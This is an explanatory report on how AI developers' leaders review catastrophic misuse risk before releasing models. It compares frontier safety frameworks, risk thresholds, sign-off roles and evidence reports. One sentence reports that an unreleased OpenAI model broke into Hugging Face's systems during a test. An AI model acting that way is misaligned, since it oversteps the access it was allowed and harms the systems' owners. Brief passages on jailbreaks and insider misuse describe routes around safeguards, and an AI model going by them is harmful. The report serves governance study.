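# Leadership review of catastrophic misuse risk inside AI companies

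## What catastrophic misuse is and why company leaders review it

Catastrophic misuse occurs when people use an AI model to cause mass death or billions of dollars in damage. The standard example is using a model to help make a biological weapon, and another is using one to help carry out a cyberattack on a power grid. Before a company releases a model more capable than its last one, the company itself has to judge whether the model would make such an act noticeably easier and whether its protections would stop a person who tried. Leadership review is the last stage of that judgement. Executives or directors with the power to stop, delay or restrict the model examine their staff's risk assessment, and the model may not be released until they record their approval, called the sign-off.

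A company sets out the rules for this review in its frontier safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the first such policy into effect on 19 September of that year. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research institute on AI governance. Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time, and to appoint an officer responsible for the policy. OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised policies of this kind, and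 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had appeared by December 2025. All twelve include some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release. The practice began as voluntary, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks and given it some legal force.

### How large a harm counts

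OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI wrote the document to meet Californian and European law, and warns that its own *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The first version of the *Preparedness Framework* set the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many people. A cyberattack that cost its victims $2 billion and killed nobody would meet the newer threshold but fall far short of the older one.

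Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, to mean the most severe harms that advanced AI might bring, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The company chose not to set a numerical threshold, and it deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Leaving out a number avoids false precision, but two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an attack that killed 200 people belongs in the review.

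A figure for deaths or dollar losses is easy to apply after an event but hard to apply beforehand. Reviewers use it to decide which scenarios staff must study. In practice, both companies test models against capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a higher level of review.

### Four routes to harm

The simplest route to catastrophic misuse is to open an account and ask the model for help. The customer need not be an expert. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree obtain and use such a weapon. Companies guard against this kind of misuse by training models to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and checking who holds an account.

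Some people will try to get past those safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. One goal archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to prepare for stronger opponents than these outsiders, including state-sponsored groups with large teams devoted to jailbreaking.

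Insiders are better placed than outsiders to misuse a model, because employees may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and a few of them could alter the model itself. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends controls that would bind everyone in a company, including its chief executive. It presents this as an aim for the whole industry and does not promise to reach it alone. The recommendation makes leadership review awkward, because the reviewers have to consider their own access along with that of other insiders.

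Finally, a thief may copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company cannot recall the copy, and anyone who has it can run the model on other machines without the company's filters and account checks, or retrain it to remove its refusals.

Safeguards against one route to misuse do not protect against another. If a company has excellent filters but weak security, its leaders will learn very little about their exposure to a capable thief from a report on the filters alone.

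### From capability test to decision

To find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company's staff begin with a capability test. They give the model questions and laboratory problems that stand in for the real task, because letting a novice try to build a pathogen would be too dangerous. The results tend to underestimate the model, because users later find better ways of prompting it and better tools to connect it to. OpenAI therefore treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

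The staff then compare the result with a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical risk if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, that enables them to create a known threat. The assistance is compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Some tests can help to show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has crossed it. OpenAI has therefore treated a model as over the threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that the company reasoned this way about the cyber abilities of its Astra model in August 2026.

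Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards, and staff estimate the residual risk that remains with them in place, weighing how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Residual risk differs from marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that from other available models and tools. A model can have high residual risk but low marginal risk if a competitor has released something equally capable with weaker protections. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging significant absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small.

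Under OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, the company documents why and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. After release, the company can monitor for those conditions through automated detection, human review and investigation of suspicious use. If they occur, it repeats the assessment.

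Every step in this chain depends on how "acceptable" is defined. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how other dangerous industries define it. The company, or preferably its regulator, first sets a risk tolerance, ideally as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. In American aviation, the regulator sets it at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If severity can't be quantified, the tolerance can be a probability for a described event. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then uses the tolerance to derive pairs of measurable limits, one for the model's ability and one for the strength of the safeguards. Any two of these three quantities determine the third, so the tolerance and the model's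 ability together determine how strong the safeguards must be.

Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had stated its risk tolerance in this form. Companies were setting it implicitly through the safeguards they chose, and most outsiders could not tell what it was. OpenAI's tiers incorporate risk estimates, but the company still describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgement based on all the evidence. When no formula determines the answer, it matters a great deal who makes the judgement.

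### Why the decision goes to leaders

The specialists who ran the tests know the evidence best, but executives control the money, the staff and the launch date. That control matters because almost every option other than simply releasing the model has a drawback for the company. A delay loses revenue, better filters need engineers whom another team wants, and tighter security slows researchers down. Executives can order these measures, while a specialist without that power can only advise. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety goals may require sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

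Leaders are also responsible for the result. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, places ultimate responsibility for managing AI risk with the executives in charge of research or product development, and advises against splitting it among several of them because sharing responsibility tends to weaken it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them.

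But the people who can stop a launch also gain from it. Campos and colleagues warn that senior managers without a board to check them can chase short-term performance and ignore risk. They add that release deadlines create pressure to compromise on safety, which is one reason they want companies to do most of the risk work before the final training run. They also note that managers at every level have an incentive to report good news, so bad news gets filtered out on the way up and leaders may see only a small fraction of the information relevant to their decision. Even a conscientious executive could therefore approve a dangerous model because the summaries they received left out evidence of the danger.

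Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Since February 2026, its policy has therefore separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to do alone. The argument may well be right, but it would also be convenient for an executive who wanted to launch. A policy that gives it weight leaves more to leaders' judgement than the 2023 commitment to pause did.

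### The three lines

Banks have long faced a similar conflict between the traders who earn the profits and the institution that bears the losses. They usually manage it with a division of labour called the three lines model. The first line builds the product and runs its controls. The second line, made up of risk and compliance specialists, supports the first and checks and challenges its work. The third line is internal audit, a team inside the company but independent of management, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. Schuett traces the model to the late 1990s or early 2000s and its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, issued a new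 version in July 2026, and The IIA's *Statements of Position* names the board as its primary audience.

In an AI company, the first line would include everyone from the researchers who train a model and the engineers who build its filters up to the executive in charge of research. Risk and legal teams do second-line work, as do bodies such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. In 2022, Schuett found that the third line was largely missing. Internal auditors at big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society, and smaller research laboratories usually had no internal auditors.

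The first two lines both belong to management, so a sign-off by the chief executive is a management decision, however sternly the second line has questioned it. Only the auditors and the board are independent of management. The auditors must stay out of the decision, because the 2026 version of the model bars them from management responsibility (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). They give directors a separate source of facts. Without it, non-executive directors, who work part-time, would depend on what the executives choose to give them.

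The three lines model has a mixed reputation. Schuett collects complaints about it, most of them from finance: companies rewarded the first line for profit over caution, and the second line was so close to the profit-makers that it adopted their outlook, or lacked the expertise to argue with them. The second line might also not notice that it saw only what the first line chose to show. Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines together reduce risk. The existing evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it is thin, such as a survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. He still thinks AI companies should adopt the three lines model, and expects most of the benefit to depend on how they do it. The complaint about expertise probably applies especially to AI companies,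 because few people can dispute a finding about virology or software exploits, and those few may well be working on the AI model under review.

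## Who signs off on a release

European and American law obliges the largest AI developers to organise their internal risk management and to publish a description of it. None of these laws specifies who must approve a release. Each company has chosen its own signatories, and the choices differ a good deal.

### What the law requires

The most detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

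The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk, its term for the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause, into four duties:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or to another suitable independent body, which supervises how the company manages the risk.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They hand parts of it down to the managers below them.
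- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, who helps the owners and checks what they do. This executive must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate and can draw on outside assessors.

Ownership, support and assurance correspond to the three lines of defense that banks use, and the board oversees all three. Smaller companies may use a lighter version.

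The ban on combining monitoring with research or product work matters most for sign-off. A head of research can be responsible for the risk from a new model, but a risk officer of similar rank who does no research or product work has to monitor how they handle it. The Code does not give the risk officer a veto, so a company could probably comply even if its head of research approved a release over the officer's objection, as long as the officer had the standing to object and the board could find out.

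California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power, to publish a framework and follow it. The developer must describe in the framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance practices ensure that this happens. The developer chooses these practices, and the Act does not require a named officer.

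A developer that violates its own statutory framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework requires two executives to approve every release, releasing a model with only one executive's approval is a violation, but almost no sign-off process would violate a framework that mentions only "appropriate governance". The penalty therefore gives lawyers a reason to keep the description of sign-off vague, though legislators presumably wanted it to be specific.

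New York's RAISE Act originally contained a firmer rule, which would have required each large developer to write a safety protocol designating senior personnel responsible for compliance. The legislature passed that version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments, which replaced the protocol with a published framework modeled on California's, with the same open-ended duty on internal governance. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could eventually ask developers who approved a given model, though the Act does not specify who must do so.

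### Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy, decide together on releases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, contains the current rules. Subject experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, a periodic document that sets out the overall risk from Anthropic's models and the reasons for its decisions about them. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also consults trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with this feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

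Sending the criticism up with the report is a sensible precaution. As Campos and colleagues warned, bad news tends to get filtered out before it reaches senior leaders, and this way the signatories see the objections in roughly their original form. After deciding, the signatories send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

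But this procedure is not quite a sign-off for each release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to launch. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model, but the drafting, feedback and approval steps are written only for the Risk Report. The provision that covers a single release is in the list of the RSO's duties, which includes "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". Anthropic does not define which decisions are "relevant".

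The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships, makes sure the work has enough resources, and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. Staff can report violations to the RSO or to another executive, and can take complaints about the RSO to a director. One person therefore interprets the rules, applies them to a launch, and hears many of the complaints about how they were applied. This might work very well with a strong officer, who would know the policy as well as anyone in the company.

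So a lot depends on who holds the post, but the policy has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the RSO, or how long they serve. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A scientist of that rank can understand the evidence and stand up to a chief executive. But Kaplan's other job was to advance the company's research, and someone with both jobs would not easily fit the monitoring role in the EU Code.

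Internal use gets less attention than public release. A Risk Report covers a model used only by employees if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from misalignment (harmful aims of the model's own) or from automating research. Being able to help with biological weapons does not by itself qualify an internal model for the report. If Anthropic starts using a covered model internally between reports, the next report explains how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable, so this review comes after use has begun. The RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions may fill the gap, but an employee intent on misuse could have access to a model for months before a Risk Report dealt with it.

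### OpenAI: one decision-maker and an advisory group

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and whether to accept the residual risk. Before that decision, staff compile a report on what the model can do and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports. It may recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI tells the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk.

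The SAG has more power early in the process than at the end. It approves the threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm, so it influences what staff test for. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision. It may also conclude that a model has not reached a threshold and recommend no further action. A mistake at any of these points could leave a dangerous model without a full examination, and the chief executive might never learn that the issue had come up.

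The SAG can only advise OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or their designate. Leadership can decide without the group's participation because, in OpenAI's wording, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that post to rotate. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board may reverse it.

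OpenAI has a second chain of responsibility for legal purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of the company's most capable models in the EU, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI names no individual in either company as the owner or monitor of the risk, although the published text is only a summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. It also does not explain whether the Irish directors could block a model's release in Europe after the chief executive had approved it. The company refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it makes deployment decisions. OpenAI's lawyers may have to consider whether that reference makes the SAG's procedure part of the framework that California can enforce.

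OpenAI applies the *Preparedness Framework* to some models it never releases, including significant internal agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) that represent a substantial increase in capability. A model that reaches the highest threshold, Critical, needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. These rules cover insiders better than a review of public launches alone would, but they leave unclear cases to the SAG.

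The people who prepare the evidence have changed since OpenAI wrote these rules. In December 2025 the company was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). In late July 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team and moved the work on biological and cyber risks to other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed in the Russian-language article *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The specialists may now sit closer to the engineers who build the safeguards. But no single team now works only on the worst cases, and the heads of the teams that took over the work have other work to deliver.

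### The replacement OpenAI has promised

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI made the change because it had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities, and because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

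OpenAI had apparently not published the new version of its framework by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated the model Critical under the existing framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the public report on the tests and safeguards of a model family released in November, still follows the categories of the April 2025 version. It also applies the old thresholds. A passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* rates both models in the family Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biological and chemical abilities. The 2025 rules on who decides therefore still seem to be in force.

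The company has nevertheless changed its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages in a model's life: research in isolated environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. This makes the rule on internal use clearer than the one in the 2025 framework, because every model now needs a review before employees use it for ordinary work.

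It is less clear who conducts that review. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews every deployment in scope. The November wording could loosely summarize the same arrangement, or it could mean that some decisions no longer go to the SAG. The new framework should settle this.

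### The other developers

The remaining companies publish much less about sign-off. Their frameworks also change, so each description below applies only to the dated version it cites.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the plan for a model that has reached a warning level. These include bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that has reached a capability threshold may go on general release only after the appropriate body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed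 up AI research, but not to internal use of models whose main danger is help with weapons or hacking.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 gives the release decision to "a leadership team", which can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the model. Research and product teams first assess the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. The framework does not identify the leadership team's members. Under the framework, Meta also limits internal access to a model it rates as high risk and stops developing one it rates as critical.

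Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, requires staff to argue in a written recommendation that safeguards have reduced the risk to a low or medium level, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that deployment will be secure and trustworthy. The executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to accept the recommendation. Microsoft is the most specific of the companies here about the case staff must make, but not about who signs off.

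Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from the same month, is more specific about which offices are involved. If a model crosses a threshold, the evaluation team reports this to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and reviews the safety report as part of the decision to launch. Because the report goes to three offices, the senior vice-president cannot easily hide a bad result. The framework does not specify which senior leaders make the final decision, or whether the senior vice-president is one of them.

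xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, names no one who approves a release in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It intends to appoint a risk owner for each main area of danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It also sets a numerical condition for deployment: the model must answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions. A number is harder to argue with than an executive, and outsiders can understand it. But somebody still has to choose the questions, and decide what happens if the model answers one in nineteen a week before launch.

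Naver, the South Korean internet company, assigns the decision to a higher level than any of the others. Under its *AI Safety Framework* of June 2024, a unit called the Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss risks. A risk management working group chooses which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. This gives real authority to people outside management. It also makes the working group's choice of issues perhaps the most important step in the process.

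| Company and document | Who prepares | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Does internal use need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal subject experts | Internal reviewers, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | No stated power over ordinary decisions; board and trustees receive them afterwards | RSO approves "relevant" deployments; some models get a later review |
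| OpenAI, April 2025, with November 2026 practice | Several teams | SAG | Chief executive or designate | Board | Yes, a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | Staff who write the safety case | No separate adviser named | A governance body, such as one of three councils | Not stated | For large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | An unnamed leadership team | Not stated | Limits on access to high-risk models |
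| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Staff who write the recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Board oversight in general terms | No separate rule |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team | No separate adviser named | Senior leadership | Not stated | No separate rule |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated | Risk owners for each area | Not stated | Not stated | No separate rule |
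| Naver, June 2024 | Future AI Center | Risk management working group | Board or its risk committee | The board is already the decision-maker | No separate rule |

"Not stated" means only that the framework doesn't include the information. Any board can overrule its chief executive under ordinary company law, and large companies have internal procedures that they do not publish. But an outsider judging the review can't rely on either, and a new employee who wants to object to a launch may not be able to find out whom to approach.

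### One signature or two

The best argument for a single signature is that everyone knows afterwards who accepted the risk. Schuett warns that shared responsibility tends to weaken, and this also applies to two signatories. The chief executive may assume that the safety officer has checked the science, while the safety officer assumes that the chief executive has weighed the consequences. A single decision-maker has no second signatory to rely on, and can also act quickly if the company has to withdraw a model overnight.

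A second signature helps only if the second person has different reasons for signing. If the chief executive can replace the safety officer at will, the officer may simply approve whatever the chief executive wants to release. An officer who is secure in the post makes a bad release much harder, with little downside. Mistakenly delaying a safe model for a few weeks loses revenue and annoys customers, while mistakenly releasing a dangerous one could kill people. That difference probably justifies the slower process for models near a capability threshold, but probably not for a minor update to a model already on sale.

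Companies can also fairly easily reduce the risk that responsibility will become unclear by having each signatory sign for something different. The safety officer can confirm that the evidence supports the risk estimate, and the chief executive can accept the remaining risk. Anthropic's policy instead makes both signatories responsible for the whole decision.

### Advice or a veto

An advisory group has some advantages over one with a veto. Its members may be franker because they can recommend a delay without having to answer for the lost revenue. People with a veto know that each use of it causes conflict with the rest of the company, so they may keep waiting for a worse case and never use it. With an advisory group, the executive who makes the decision also remains responsible for it.

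OpenAI's rule against filibustering also has a sensible purpose. If attackers find a way around a model's safeguards, nobody should have to wait for a committee before switching the model off. The framework provides a fast track for such urgent cases, but the rule is not limited to them. Leadership could also use it to release a model before the SAG has finished its work.

A company could keep the benefit without most of the danger by setting different rules for restricting a model and releasing one. The chief executive, acting alone, could stop, delay or restrict a model at any time, but could release one only after the advisory group had given its recommendation in writing. The group would still have no veto, so this is a modest requirement for a decision of this size.

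### To whom the safety officer answers

A safety officer who reports to the chief executive attends launch planning meetings, hears about problems early and can often fix them before anyone has to refuse a release. An officer who reports only to the board is more independent, but colleagues may stop telling them things. Part-time directors are also poorly placed to supervise the officer's daily work.

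Banks have settled on a compromise in which the chief risk officer can work with the chief executive every day without depending on the chief executive's goodwill to keep the job. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators, recommends in its 2015 principles on corporate governance that the officer have direct access to the board, and that the board or its risk committee approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. If the officer loses the post, the bank should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

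An AI company could copy these rules at very little cost. Anthropic already has part of the structure, since directors can hear complaints about the RSO, but its policy does not protect an RSO who refuses to approve a model. OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group no comparable protection. The EU Code requires the monitoring executive to be separate from research and product work, which removes one conflict of interest, but the executive can still fear losing their job.

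### A named person or a committee

Committees combine expertise that no single executive has. A virologist, a security engineer and a lawyer may each notice a different flaw in a risk assessment. A group is also harder to pressure in private than one person. Google DeepMind's councils and Naver's board committee have both these advantages.

A committee can approve something without any of its members feeling that they did, and outsiders may be unable to tell which committee acted. Google DeepMind lists three councils as examples of bodies that might approve a plan, so readers of its framework cannot tell which of them cleared a particular model, or whether one that objected could stop the others. Terms like "senior leadership" and "a leadership team" are worse, because there is no membership list against which to check who was present.

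The two forms work best together, with a committee to examine the evidence and a named person to accept the risk. OpenAI's basic structure follows this pattern and is good. Its weaknesses are in the detailed rules around it.

### Signs of a weak design

Open-ended delegation is the easiest of these weaknesses to miss. OpenAI's chief executive may hand the decision to anyone they choose, and Microsoft's executive officers may also use delegates. Neither framework sets a minimum rank for the delegate or excludes the executive whose product is up for release. Some delegation is unavoidable, because OpenAI releases models more often than it used to and a chief executive could not properly study every update. But a better rule would list the decisions that nobody may delegate, starting with the first release of any model that crosses a new threshold.

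Anthropic's policy does not say what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree about a release, which is when a clear rule is most needed. The natural reading is that both must sign, so a refusal by either blocks approval, but the policy does not state this or provide for an appeal. The same policy does have a rule for deciding whether the public version of a Risk Report leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. It is treated as leaving out too much if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trustees thinks so. The same approach would work for releases, with an objection from either signatory being enough to hold the release.

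When OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) disagree, leadership's decision prevails. The company documents the SAG's reasoning and publishes its own reasoning for major deployments. But the framework does not require anyone to tell the board when the chief executive has rejected the group's advice. Directors can ask for this information, but they would first have to suspect that the advice had been rejected.

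The SAG's annual terms could make this worse, because a member who argues against a launch in March may need the same chief executive to reappoint them in June. If that member is not reappointed, the others may conclude that objecting puts their own seats at risk, even if the chief executive dismissed no one and intended no punishment. Longer terms would help, although OpenAI gives the fresh views that new members bring as a reason for keeping terms short. It would also help to require the board to approve appointments and hear why a member has left.

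Vague words in a framework can let a company skip a step without breaking its promise. Examples are a review that "may" take place, an approval of "relevant" decisions and a referral to "appropriate" bodies. Readers can test a framework on a particular case, such as a model that has just crossed a threshold for biological weapons and is due to launch on Thursday, with the safety officer opposed. They should be able to work out from the framework who decides on Wednesday evening, what happens if they disagree, and who will hear about it on Friday.

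## Preparing the evidence and testing it before the decision

A chief executive deciding on a release learns nearly everything about its dangers from a file that other people wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for this file. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a Capability Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on how well the company could contain it. OpenAI adopted a similar pair in April 2025 and acknowledged the similarity. Anthropic has since replaced its two reports with a single Risk Report.

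### OpenAI's two reports

The Capabilities Report starts from automated tests that measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. Before running them, OpenAI sets a score that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Its tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from initial idea to release of the agent, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Staff also test whether the model can use other tools, for instance to order ingredients online. They send the scores to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with anything they noticed that should affect how the group interprets the scores.

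The SAG can then ask for a "deep dive", slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies, consultations with experts, and attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI relies on automated tests for the first check because it now releases models so often. If the scores stay below the preset level, the SAG may close the matter, and an ability the tests missed may get no further attention before release. OpenAI also runs periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still work. These should catch some missed abilities, though perhaps only after a model has been released.

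The Safeguards Report sets out the protections for a model that has crossed a threshold. Staff list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards, and choose a measure and a pass mark for every safeguard. They can argue that users will be unable to get the dangerous help, that monitors will catch anyone who does before much harm is done, or that only trustworthy people will have access. OpenAI suggests measures for each argument, such as how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak, how quickly the company fixes a known one, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. The report also gives the residual risk and any notable limitations in its information.

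Before 2025, OpenAI checked safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every test question scores zero, but that score doesn't show how the model responds when someone disguises the question.

When judging the safeguards, the SAG also considers which dangerous models other companies have released and how well those companies protect them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 changes to the framework divided safety experts.

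In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases, though it did not claim that they met the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

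### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report covers all its publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It first describes which threats the company studied and why, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, and how effective they are. It then analyzes the remaining risk from each threat and the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify the overall risk. OpenAI does not require its Safeguards Report to cover benefits.

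Anthropic must also report safety goals that it missed and noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from the description in the previous report. This gives the staff who write the file a reason to avoid overstatement, because they know their successors will have to account for it.

Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually some outsiders criticise it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) for approval, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The drafters may revise the report, but the feedback goes with it, so its readers can still see the objections that prompted the changes. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other developers' models would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the LTBT must also approve the report. An executive who wants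 to launch will often find that argument attractive, so it makes sense to require more people to accept it.

### What a usable file contains

Leaders need to know who might misuse the model and how, what the tests found, how hard the testers tried, how well the safeguards worked, what remains uncertain, and who disagrees. Both companies cover the first two well, but their written requirements give less detail on the testers' effort and on disagreement.

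| What leaders need | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Ways the release could lead to severe harm, under threat models the SAG has approved | The threats studied and the reasons for choosing them |
| Test results | Scores from automated tests, with deep dives if the SAG asks | Results for each model, including outside tests where appropriate |
| Testers' effort | General rules on method, but no separate entry in either report | No separate entry |
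| Strength of safeguards | A measure and a pass mark for each safeguard | A discussion of effectiveness |
| Remaining uncertainty | Notable limitations, and observations that affect how to read the scores | Any other considerations material to the analysis |
| Dissent | Outside opinions if the SAG wants them, but no entry for a minority view | Internal feedback, attached to the report |

When a model fails a test, how much the result shows depends on how hard the testers tried. "The model could not complete the task" might describe one engineer's afternoon or a month's work by four virologists. A good entry gives the testers' hours, expertise and tools. It also records whether results were still improving when testing stopped, since that would suggest that more testing might have improved them further.

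The SAG's chair can settle the group's final position, so the chief executive could receive a single recommendation even when the group is divided. Adding a page for minority views would take almost no effort. A dissent is most useful in the dissenter's own words, with a note on what evidence would change their mind.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

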